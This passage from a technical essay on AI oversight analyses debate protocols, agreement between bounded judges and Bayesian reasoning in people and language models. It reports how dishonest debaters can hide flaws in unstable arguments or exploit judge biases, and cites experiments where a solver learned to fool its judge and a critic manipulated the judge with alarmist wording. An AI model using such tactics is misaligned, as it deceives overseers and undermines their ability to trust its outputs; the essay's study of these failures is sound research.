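Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps. Both debaters know that exactly one step is false, and neither has any idea which. The right probability for each step is 99%. But the steps can't all be true, so the argument gives no support to its conclusion. A judge who multiplies the probabilities as if the steps were independent gets

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

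The judge has assessed every step correctly and still gets the conclusion wrong, because the individual probabilities leave out how the steps are related. If 100 steps each have probability 99%, the probability that all of them are true can be anything from 0 to 99%. It is 99% if the steps are either all true or all false, for example because they all rest on one assumption. It is 0 if there is always exactly one error. The evaluator who treated two alarms as independent made the same kind of mistake.

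The correct calculation takes each step's probability given that the earlier steps are true:

$$\frac{99}{100} \times \frac{98}{99} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0}{1} = 0.$$

Barnes and Christiano's rules already required debaters to condition their answers on earlier ones. This lets Bob correctly state that the argument fails, but it doesn't help him find the error.

Checking a few steps can make the judge's estimate worse. If ten randomly chosen steps are true, a judge who multiplies the steps' probabilities raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 40%. An honest argument with 100 true steps would look much the same to the judge, since a dishonest opponent could say that one of them is false without saying which. To have a 95% chance of finding a single error, the judge has to check 95 of 100 steps, or 950,000 of a million.

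Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish a claim only if the argument for it is short enough to search, or robust enough that overturning it would take many errors. Debaters limited to polynomial time seem to reach only the complexity class MA instead of PSPACE. In MA, a fast randomised judge checks a written proof.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the prover-estimator protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob does not need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, chooses which subclaim to pursue, and Bob, the estimator, only supplies probabilities. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and joined as co-authors for the July 2026 version described here.

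The parties agree in advance on a number $\rho$, which limits how fragile Alice's argument may be. The levels of the debate are numbered from $d$ down to 0.

1. Alice answers the original question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability for "yes". Alice receives an opening reward that averages $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability $\hat p$ for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
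3. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims. A rule known to everyone determines the claim's answer from the answers to the subclaims.
4. Bob gives a joint distribution over all $2^q$ combinations of answers.
5. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's distribution and applies the rule, which gives an outcome of 1 or 0. If Alice said "too low" at level $k$, she receives $(\text{outcome} - \hat p)/\rho^k$. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of this, and if she said "about right", nothing.
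6. Alice picks a subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes the new $\hat p$, and the debate moves down a level.

At level 0 a human decides whether the remaining claim is true, and that answer replaces the outcome in step 5. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice profits when Bob's later estimates or the human's answer contradict his earlier estimates in the direction she predicted. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level.

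In the 100-step argument, Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it probability 0. He also believes that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. Every draw from this distribution makes the conclusion false, which agrees with his estimate of 0. Whichever step Alice picks, saying that Bob's estimate of 0.99 is too low wins her 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses her 0.99 with probability 0.01, so she gains nothing on average. If Bob had treated the steps as independent, his estimates for them would have implied a 37% probability for the conclusion, and Alice could have profited from the inconsistency. Bob therefore needs the right joint distribution over the steps, but he doesn't need to know which step is false.

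Now suppose Alice is honest. She claims that most of nine studies found an effect, and in fact six did. With $\rho = 3$ and a single split, her average rewards are:

| What Bob does | Opening | After the split | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives honest estimates throughout | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Denies the claim, then is honest about the studies | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Denies the claim and shades the studies to match | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

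In the last row, Bob's distribution makes a random two of the six positive studies false, so each of the six has probability 2/3 of being true. Alice picks one and says "too low", the human confirms the study, and she earns $1 - 2/3$. Bob loses what Alice gains, so he does best by being honest.

### What the theorem guarantees

The first half of the main theorem applies when an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and all her splits meet the stability condition explained below. She can then secure an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob, however powerful. If each condition fails on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least a fraction $1 - 2\gamma$ of them.

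The other half covers every Alice and does not assume stability. For each strategy she might use, some Bob of limited size holds her average reward to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where a larger Bob allows a smaller $\eta$. An Alice who is wrong a tenth of the time therefore earns about a tenth less than an honest one, and training that maximises her reward should make her answers more accurate. The result is for an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then plays his best response. To approximate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

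The second half relies on computational indistinguishability. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible test can tell their samples apart. Here, a test takes the question, Bob's probabilities and a list of answers to the subclaims, and classifies the answers as either the true ones or a draw from Bob's distribution. Bob's probabilities are good enough if every test of limited size that can call on Alice's strategy does little better than chance, on average over the questions. Alice's rewards amount to tests of this kind, so she can't earn much from errors she can't detect.

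The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever one of Alice's tests can tell his distribution from the truth, the proof shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. After at most about $2^q/\delta^2$ shifts, no test has an advantage of $\delta$ or more. The final Bob carries out these shifts in order, using Alice's strategy as a subroutine.

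Nobody can run this construction, because choosing each shift requires the true answers. So the theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. He may also be very large. For a question of $n$ bits, his size is of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}.$$

With nine-way splits, five levels, $\rho = 3$ and $\eta$ set to a tenth of the honest reward, the bound exceeds $10^{18}$ operations per bit of the question, ignoring the constant factor. The full tree has only 59,049 final claims, so checking them all would take less computation. Under this bound, the protocol takes less computation than exhaustive checking only if $\rho^2$ is smaller than $q$ and the debate is deep enough. "Comparable effort" between Bob and Alice therefore describes how the required computation grows, and may be far from true in practice.

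### Stable and unstable arguments

A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the rule gives the wrong answer about the claim with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, no matter how the errors are related. The 2025 definition used conditional probabilities, which caused the error in the theorem.

Take a claim that is true if at least $t$ of its subclaims are, and suppose that $a$ of them are. Overturning it means changing $a - t + 1$ answers, and the smallest $\rho$ that works is

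$$\rho = \frac{a}{a-t+1}.$$

| What the claim needs | What is true | Smallest $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 10 subclaims | All 10 | 1 |
| A majority of 99 studies | All 99 | 2.0 |
| A majority of 99 studies | 66 | 3.9 |
| A majority of 99 studies | 50 | 50 |
| All of 100 steps | All 100 | 100 |

A two-thirds majority is fairly stable, because Bob can't deny it without being wrong by about a quarter on at least one study. A majority of one is unstable, and so is a chain in which every step matters. In the 100-step argument, errors of 1% per step are just enough to make the conclusion wrong with certainty.

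Without stability, an honest Alice may not get enough credit. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 1% off on each step, so Alice earns 0.01. With $\rho = 3$, Bob would lose 1/9 by telling the truth, so he prefers to lie. The protocol then rejects true and false arguments alike. Setting $\rho = 100$ would restore Bob's incentive to be honest, but it would reduce Alice's guaranteed reward to 1/10,000, which training would struggle to detect.

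### Replacing the estimates with a random choice

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get stronger guarantees for the same class of problems from a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob calculates the smallest $\rho$ for that split, which complexity theorists call fractional block sensitivity. If this value exceeds the agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the result, and the debate continues on that one. A human judges the last claim.

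If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her and the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be lies. A random pick from the 66 hits a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. In general, an Alice who gives a wrong answer loses a debate with $d$ levels with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}.$$

With five levels and $\rho = 4$, that is one in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates give a 95% chance of catching her. By comparison, a full tree of 99-way splits has 9.5 billion final claims.

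This guarantee holds for each question separately, while the prover-estimator guarantee is an average over questions. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, so training doesn't have to find a different Bob for each Alice. The guarantee still requires Alice to find a stable way to split the problem and to know the answers to the subclaims. Everyone must also agree on the rule that combines them, and the human must judge the final claim correctly.

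Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box. If every split in a tree has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and no two final claims are the same, a checker with an error rate of at most 5% needs at least $0.9\rho^d$ human judgments, even if it sees the whole tree and can question Alice freely. In a 100-step chain, for example, the false step may be the one the checker is least likely to examine, so $m$ checks find it with probability at most $m/100$.

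The lower bound counts judgments that either Bob or the judge obtains, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may need only one human answer but the honest debater works through the whole computation. It also does not rule out a Bob who understands the subject well enough to guess where the flaw is. Li and colleagues' Bob never assesses whether a subclaim is true, so such knowledge would not help him, and a short program could play his role in the examples with studies.

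If an argument is stable enough, the second AI may be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how one AI can prove the result of a computation that relies on human answers, provided that changing any small fraction $\varepsilon$ of those answers would not change the result. Against a dishonest AI limited to polynomial time, the judge needs a number of human answers proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas a debate can split the problem as it goes.

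### How far the estimator replaces an ideal judge

An ideal Bayesian judge would know the factors of Alice's large number and give each range a probability of 0 or 1. Bob gives the same high probability to ranges that look alike. That is enough to stop Alice from gaining by lying, but it is much weaker than having the correct posterior, and it holds only on average over one source of questions. An overseer can use the protocol to train Alice, but not to get a reliable probability that a particular answer is right.

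Bob's estimates also only have to be good enough that Alice can't detect errors in them. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two must have similar knowledge and computing power, as copies of the same model would, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is stronger. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that Alice could steer the debate towards subjects on which people are predictably biased. Irving agreed that this is a serious problem that has to be addressed partly outside the protocol.

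Whoever sets the protocol's rule for combining subclaims has to do part of the Bayesian reasoning. For the two alarms on a piece of code, that rule would have to account for the unfamiliar library. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the Bayesian structure of Scientist AI.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the one published attempt to train a prover and an estimator, which failed. The experiments used Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on questions about long passages, and stronger models judged the final claims. In the run with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover hardly changed. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drift away from the original claim and the estimates are close to 50%.

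Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they deny that scale alone explains it. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because the models were small, the debates shallow and the final verdicts noisy. It also included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so it provides little evidence about whether the protocol resists them.

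Ordinary debate has had more success. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained one model to solve competition mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions, with a third as judge. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without it and training on the correct answers. But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge, using capital letters and describing flaws as "catastrophic". In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its criticism, accuracy collapsed.

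*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improves on consultancy, where a single AI argues its case, once the judge is above a certain level of ability. This result does not test whether debaters can overcome obfuscated arguments. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem.

### Whether real arguments are stable

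A review of scientific evidence can be stable if many studies support the same conclusion, but a mathematical proof usually isn't, because one false step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

Safety claims often resemble proofs. If a program is safe only when all fifty of its modules are, the claim "this program is safe" has $\rho = 50$. If exactly one module is unsafe, the claim "this program is unsafe" has $\rho = 1$. A debate with a low limit on $\rho$ can therefore accept a well-supported claim that a program is unsafe, but not a module-by-module argument that a program is safe. This is cautious, but an overseer also needs a way to approve safe programs.

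Alice could look for a defence with more redundancy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large code change whose tests overlap enough that the case for it survives doubts about any one test. If the rule takes the majority of three audits, and all three found no problem, $\rho$ is only 1.5. But the protocol also requires the rule to give the right answer whenever the subclaims' answers are right, and three clean audits don't guarantee that a program is safe. Alice may therefore have a stable argument that most audits found nothing, but only an unstable one that the program is safe.

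The physics debates give some evidence that honest arguments can be unstable. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around thirty claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes thought the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also thought it was easy to find cases with no compact, stable argument, such as a model's knowledge of how to translate a language it has learned without any translated examples, so she did not think the new protocol should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

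Researchers do not yet know how often stable arguments exist for the questions overseers care about. Jacob Pfau proposed studying this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof, so checking each step would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

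## Agreement between judges with limited computation

Besides listening to two opponents debate, a judge can work with colleagues. Several people, or a person and an AI, can tell one another how probable they think a hypothesis is and revise their estimates until they agree. If each knows something the others don't, they may reach a better answer than any of them could alone. It is less clear whether they can also avoid the computation that an ideal Bayesian judge needs.

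### Aumann's theorem

Suppose one of nine equally likely code changes introduced a bug, which is dangerous only if it came from change 3 or 4. Ada can tell from her log whether the bug came from changes 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben can tell from his whether it came from changes 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows what kind of log the other has. The bug came from change 1, so Ada puts the probability that it is dangerous at 1/3, and Ben puts it at 1/2. They take turns announcing their probabilities.

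1. Ada says 1/3. She would say the same if her log pointed to 4–6, so Ben learns only that the bug isn't in 7–9, which he already knew.
2. Ben says 1/2. For changes 5 and 6 he would have said 0, so this rules them out, but Ada had already done so.
3. Ada says 1/3 again. If the bug had come with change 4, Ben's answer would have left her with that change alone, and she would now say 1. So Ben can rule out change 4.
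4. Ben says 1/3.

They agree without showing each other their logs, and Ben changes his mind because Ada repeats a number he has already heard.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same prior cannot "agree to disagree", because their posteriors must be equal if they are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, and so on. To see why the posteriors must be equal, consider all the possibilities consistent with what is common knowledge. Ada's information divides them into groups, and her posterior is the same number $p$ in every group, so the probability over all of them together is also $p$. The same reasoning with Ben's groups gives his number $q$, so $p = q$. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later showed that taking turns, as Ada and Ben do, always ends in agreement if the number of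 possibilities is finite.

### Few messages, much computation

A conversation that ends eventually might still last longer than a lifetime. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) shows that it need not. Two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 will be within $\varepsilon$ of each other, except with probability $\delta$, after at most

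$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages. For $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, that is 1,000 messages, however much the two people know.

The proof tracks the average of a judge's squared estimate over all possible states of the world. As long as the two judges have more than a $\delta$ chance of disagreeing by more than $\varepsilon$, each message raises this average by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. The average can't exceed 1, so that chance must fall to $\delta$ or below within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages. This bound grows by only a constant factor if the judges just send "high", "low" or "medium" to compare their estimate with that of an outsider who has heard only the conversation.

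Real arguments look very different from arguments between ideal Bayesians who share a prior. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5% chance and Alice gives them 90%. If both are ideal Bayesians, then after Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect his next one to be 90% on average, because the possible upward and downward shifts from what he knows and she doesn't cancel out.

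The bound covers only the number of messages, not the computation needed to compose them. To simulate the conversation with limited computation, Aaronson has Alice draw random states of the world that fit what she knows. For each of these, she draws states that Bob would consider possible if it were the true state, then for each of those, states that Alice would consider possible, and so on, with one level for each message. When Bob sends a message, she gives more weight to the samples that would have made him likely to send it. Both add a little random noise to the numbers they announce, because otherwise a tiny sampling error near a threshold could change a message. The simulation succeeds if a referee with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish the transcript from one between ideal Bayesians.

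The amount of computation doesn't depend on how much the two judges know, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at one half, sixteen messages are enough, yet the simulation calls its basic subroutines more than $2^{36864}$ times. Aaronson expected better analysis to reduce the exponent considerably, and he concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement.

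That conclusion depends on what the subroutines do. One of them draws random states that fit everything Alice or Bob knew before the conversation. Anyone who can do this can estimate a posterior by counting, and Dagum and Luby's theorem implies that no fast method can estimate one for every network if NP problems are hard for randomised algorithms. So the result shows that people who can already form their own Bayesian opinions can also combine them, but it doesn't help a judge who can't form one.

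### Panels whose members watch one another

Even simple opinions can be hard to combine when more than two people are involved. Suppose a program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Several inspectors examine it independently, and each has a 50% chance of finding a problem if the program is unsafe and a 10% chance if it is safe. Each of three supervisors hears from two inspectors and calls the program unsafe if either found a problem, which is the correct Bayesian verdict with these numbers. A director hears only the supervisors' verdicts, and all three are "unsafe".

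| Who hears from whom | Probability that the program is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Six inspectors, two for each supervisor | 98% |
| Three inspectors, with a supervisor for each pair | 95% |
| Four inspectors, one of whom reports to all three supervisors | 85% |

In the last arrangement, one inspector's finding can account for all three verdicts. A director who treated the verdicts as independent would say 98% every time. To get the right answer, the director has to consider every combination of findings that would have led the supervisors to their verdicts, and $n$ inspectors can have $2^n$ combinations of findings.

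*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can compute the correct Bayesian judgments for every group. In its model, honest people in a network share a common prior, and each receives one private signal. In every round, each person tells those who can see them which state of the world is more probable. The first two rounds are easy to compute because the first announcements reveal the private signals, and everyone can then add up the evidence they have seen. By the third round, working out the right announcement is NP-hard.

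The proof uses a large version of the director's problem. When every supervisor says "unsafe", the inspectors who found problems must include at least one from each supervisor's pair. Finding the size of the smallest such group is a standard hard problem called vertex cover. In some networks every such group contains at least 99.9% of the inspectors, so nearly all of them must have found a problem, which is very strong evidence. In others a group of 85% is enough, and very likely fewer than 99.8% found a problem. The proof gives the director one more source, whose evidence favors "safe" with a strength between the two cases. The correct posterior for "unsafe" is then almost 1 in the first kind of network and almost 0 in the second, and telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard. A rough estimate is therefore as hard to guarantee as an exact one. A similar result holds if people announce their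 full posteriors instead of verdicts.

Longer conversations can be even harder to reason about. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) starts from a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula. It builds a network where one person's posterior is almost 1 if the first player can win and almost 0 otherwise. If a member's verdict depends on solving a game with $k$ turns, the people who hear that verdict have to reason about a game with $k+1$ turns. Fifty kinds of private signal are enough for this construction.

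As Liu points out, the difficulty in these networks comes from the many combinations of signals that other people may have received. Each person's own evidence is not difficult to interpret, whereas a single judge may be unable to interpret one complicated signal. The results are worst-case, and the 2017 proof relies on combinations of signals that are exponentially unlikely. Hązła and colleagues leave open whether the computation is hard for typical panels.

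Hązła and colleagues cite earlier theorems that a panel of ideal judges eventually settles on one verdict if information can travel from any judge to any other, and that under suitable conditions large panels almost always settle on the right one. But the general method that Hązła and colleagues describe for computing the judges' announcements takes about $10^{15}$ steps for 20 judges with yes-or-no signals, and about $10^{27}$ for 40.

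An overseer who sets up a panel can avoid much of this by choosing who sees what. If there is a finite set of possible verdicts and each member directly sees the verdicts of everyone who influences them, even indirectly, the member can work out each colleague's evidence separately, which makes inference fast. In the example, the director should hear directly from the inspectors. With four inspectors, the director's answer is 46% after one finding and 99.8% after four. The supervisors' three verdicts can be the same in both cases.

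### Many people and many objectives

People overseeing an AI usually have to agree on more than one question. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as an agreement problem. $N$ agents, some human and some AI, must agree on $M$ tasks, such as judging whether an output is helpful or respects privacy. Each task has $D$ possible states and a score between 0 and 1 for each state. The agents need not share a prior. They succeed if, on every task, each pair of agents has expected scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability above $1-\delta$.

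For some choices of tasks and priors, any protocol needs on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, even if the agents are honest and have unlimited computing power. Ten times as many tasks means ten times as many bits, and ten times as many agents means a hundred times as many.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The formula supports this only if the number of separate values is enormous, such as when it grows as fast as the number of possible states. The work required grows in proportion to the number of values, so a list of a thousand would be manageable. The bound also comes from tasks chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't rule out less work when values are related and agreement on one helps with the others.

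Differing priors can be a more serious obstacle. Nayebi's protocol has the agents first build a common prior and then proceed much as in Aaronson's, and it takes at most on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. The term with $D$ is the cost of building the common prior. If a hundred yes-or-no facts describe a state, $D$ is about $10^{30}$. For protocols that build a common prior in this way, and in which each bit shifts the odds by a limited factor, Nayebi proves that a cost proportional to $D$ is sometimes unavoidable, unless the priors were very close to begin with.

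Nayebi extends Aaronson's simulation for agents with limited computation and obtains running times exponential in $D$. Even with two agents, one task, a common prior and tolerances of one half, the formula gives about $10^{10^{13}}$ subroutine calls. This is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that agreement requires that many calls. Aaronson's analysis of nearly the same case gives about $10^{11{,}000}$, which is far smaller but still infeasible.

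Protocols that rely on samples drawn in advance, as Aaronson's does, face a lower bound on the number of samples they need. If two priors differ only on an event with a probability of around $e^{-D}$, the agents need about $e^D$ samples to detect the difference. Priors that close give almost identical expected scores, so the difference matters only when evidence points to the rare event, but an overseer worried about rare disasters has to care about those cases.

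Nayebi infers from this that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in the measure used to train it, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The sampling bound shows that some rare states will go unchecked, but it doesn't show that a trained AI will find and exploit them, which depends on how the AI searches.

The recommendations are reasonable even if the strongest conclusions are not. Nayebi advises overseers to agree on a small set of values instead of specifying everything, and to concentrate checks on situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, for example by deliberately searching for failures. He also suggests designing exchanges between people and AI that exploit the structure of the task, since the general bounds assume it has none.

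### Calibration in place of Bayes' rule

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel et al., 2024) avoids the computation that ideal Bayesian reasoning needs by requiring less of the participants. In its main example, a doctor and a predictive model consider one patient a day. The model has learned from more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data. They exchange estimates until the estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and then they learn what happened to the patient.

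The doctor and the model only have to be conversation-calibrated; they don't have to compute a posterior or share a prior. The model is conversation-calibrated if the event happens on 60% of the days when the doctor says 40% and the model replies 60%, and if the event's frequency also matches the model's reply for every other pair of numbers at every round of the conversation. The doctor has to meet the same condition when replying to the model.

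On those days the doctor's 40% has an average squared error of 0.28, and the model's 60% has one of 0.24. The improvement is 0.04, the square of the gap between the two estimates. In general, a calibrated reply that differs from the last estimate by more than $\varepsilon$ lowers the average squared error by more than $\varepsilon^2$. The error can't fall below zero, so long disagreements must be rare. On all but a fraction $\delta$ of days, the two agree within

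$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds, provided there are enough days. This matches Aaronson's bound, and longer conversations come with larger gains in accuracy.

If the doctor and the model exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, they need at most $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds before each one's estimates rate the other's recommendation nearly as good as their own. With both tolerances at 10%, the limit is 100 rounds, compared with 1,000 for exchanging probabilities. The limit doesn't grow with the number of possible outcomes.

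A fast algorithm can turn any predictive model into a participant that approximately meets the condition, by adjusting the model's answers based on past outcomes. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because a calibrated forecaster's probability has to be right only on average over all the days that produced the same pair of numbers, whereas an ideal judge's has to be right given every detail of the evidence. Someone who always gives the overall rate of unsafe code is also calibrated, and two people who do this will agree immediately.

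For oversight, the harder condition to meet is that participants learn the true outcome every day. A doctor usually finds out whether a patient recovered, but an overseer may never find out whether an AI's argument was sound or its code contained a hidden flaw. Calibrating on cases with known answers helps only if the new cases resemble them. The doctor must also be calibrated, and an algorithm on the model's side can't ensure that.

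### Agreeing on an error

Aaronson's bound concerns only how closely the participants agree with each other. He calculates the chance of agreement from their own prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, the theorem gives no guarantee about what they will conclude.

In the earlier example where an unfamiliar library could set off both a scanner and an AI reviewer, suppose Ada knows that the scanner raised an alarm and Ben knows that the reviewer did. Both wrongly believe the two alarms are independent. Each starts at 30%. When Ada announces her figure, Ben infers that she has seen an alarm and moves to 77%. He announces his new figure, and she moves to 77% as well. They now agree and have shared everything they know, but the correct posterior is 63%.

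Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share such mistakes because they have the same training. Their agreement may show only that they started from the same assumptions. An AI rewarded for agreeing with a human judge can earn the reward just by repeating what the judge already believes.

Even when their common prior is correct, judges can agree without sharing useful evidence. Suppose a program is unsafe exactly when it has an odd number of faults. Ada knows whether the number in the first half is odd, and Ben knows the same about the second half. If odd and even are equally likely in each half, independently of the other, both judges give a 50% chance that the program is unsafe. They already agree, so the conversation ends. If each had told the other whether their half had an odd number of faults, both would have known whether the program was unsafe.

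Agreement works better when the participants' evidence overlaps, so that each piece adds less once the other is known. The parity example lacks this overlap, since each piece is worthless without the other. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies two parties who advise a third on what to do. It finds that some earlier assumptions of this kind limit the problem to cases that a fixed number of bits of communication can solve. For problems that need more communication, the payoff from agreement can fall exponentially with the number of bits needed. The parties may therefore do better to exchange selected evidence than to repeat their conclusions.

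Honest people with a common prior and unlimited computation can't agree to disagree, so when judges do, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold. Aaronson describes a result by Robin Hanson about people who try to be Bayesian but lack the computing power. Under certain assumptions, if two of them agree to disagree about the world, they must also disagree about something that doesn't depend on the state of the world, such as the result of a calculation. An overseer who can identify that calculation can have it checked with a sum-check proof or a debate, without first deciding which judge to trust.

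## How closely people and language models approximate Bayesian updating

Psychologists began comparing people with Bayes' rule in the 1960s, using problems whose exact posterior is easy to calculate by hand. In an experiment that Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones, putting each back before the next draw. Most people put the probability of the mostly red bag at 70–80%. The correct answer is about 97%, because each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so four more reds than blues make the odds about 30 to 1. Edwards called this tendency to update too little conservatism. He estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

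Other problems produce the opposite error, base-rate neglect, in which people give the evidence so much weight that the prior hardly matters. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys told 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. If the test catches every case, the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 answered 95%.

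General advice to trust evidence more, or less, would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. It works better to present the numbers as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. For example, of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the healthy ones also test positive. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. About 4% of people solved such problems when they saw probabilities, and about 24% when they saw natural frequencies. An overseer can easily report a scanner's results this way, for example by saying that it flags 40 of 50 unsafe pieces of code and 95 of 950 safe ones. Even with natural frequencies, though, about three quarters of people get such problems wrong.

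### What a few mental samples can explain

Resource-rational analysis treats some of these errors as a tradeoff between accuracy and effort. Suppose people judge probabilities by imagining cases drawn from the posterior, and each case takes time. In the poker-chip problem, a person who imagines a single case and bets on the bag in that case is right $0.97^2 + 0.03^2 = 94\%$ of the time. The ideal judge is right 97% of the time, so more samples would gain little. *One and Done?* (Vul and colleagues, 2014) makes the general argument.

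Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, describe a version called the Bayesian sampler. In this model, people know that a few samples are unreliable, so they pull their estimates towards 50%. If $k$ of $N$ imagined cases contain the event, the estimate is

$$\frac{k+\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. With three samples and $\beta = 1$, a person whose samples come from the correct posterior of 97% will answer 78% on average. That is within the range Edwards reported, so conservatism may be what careful use of very few samples looks like.

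The same formula can produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. Suppose A has a probability of 20% and "A and B" has a probability of 15%, and people draw ten samples for A but only three for the more complicated "A and B". Their average estimates are then 25% for A and 29% for "A and B".

Base-rate neglect doesn't fit this account. The pull towards 50% can't take an average estimate past 50%, and a person sampling from a posterior of 2% would rarely see even one sick patient. The 27 people who answered 95% seem to have answered a different question, perhaps how often the test is right about a healthy person. Spending more time on that calculation would have given them the same answer.

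A shortage of samples also doesn't easily explain large inconsistencies in people's probability judgments. Imannezhad and colleagues analysed answers from 553 Americans who, before the 2020 presidential election, had judged the chances of Biden or Trump winning various states. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. On average, people's totals were off by 125 percentage points. Someone who drew no samples and answered 50% four times would be off by only 100, and the Bayesian sampler can't produce a larger average error than that if all four judgments use the same number of samples. In the full study of 1,451 people, a rival model fitted the answers better. It uses mathematics from quantum theory to represent how thinking about one event changes a person's judgment of the next.

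The sampling account also assumes that people can draw cases that fit the evidence, which is the hard part of inference in a large network. It explains people's errors on small problems better than it could explain their success on large ones.

### Language models that know how the evidence arises

Imannezhad and colleagues put the same election questions to GPT-5 in 553 runs that matched the participants' age, gender, education and home state. They told it to answer by first impression and showed it only its last seven answers. It committed a conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of the relevant judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. The total of its probabilities for the four combinations differed from 100% by about 0.1 percentage points. GPT-5's training data might have included the election result, but that alone wouldn't make its probabilities add up.

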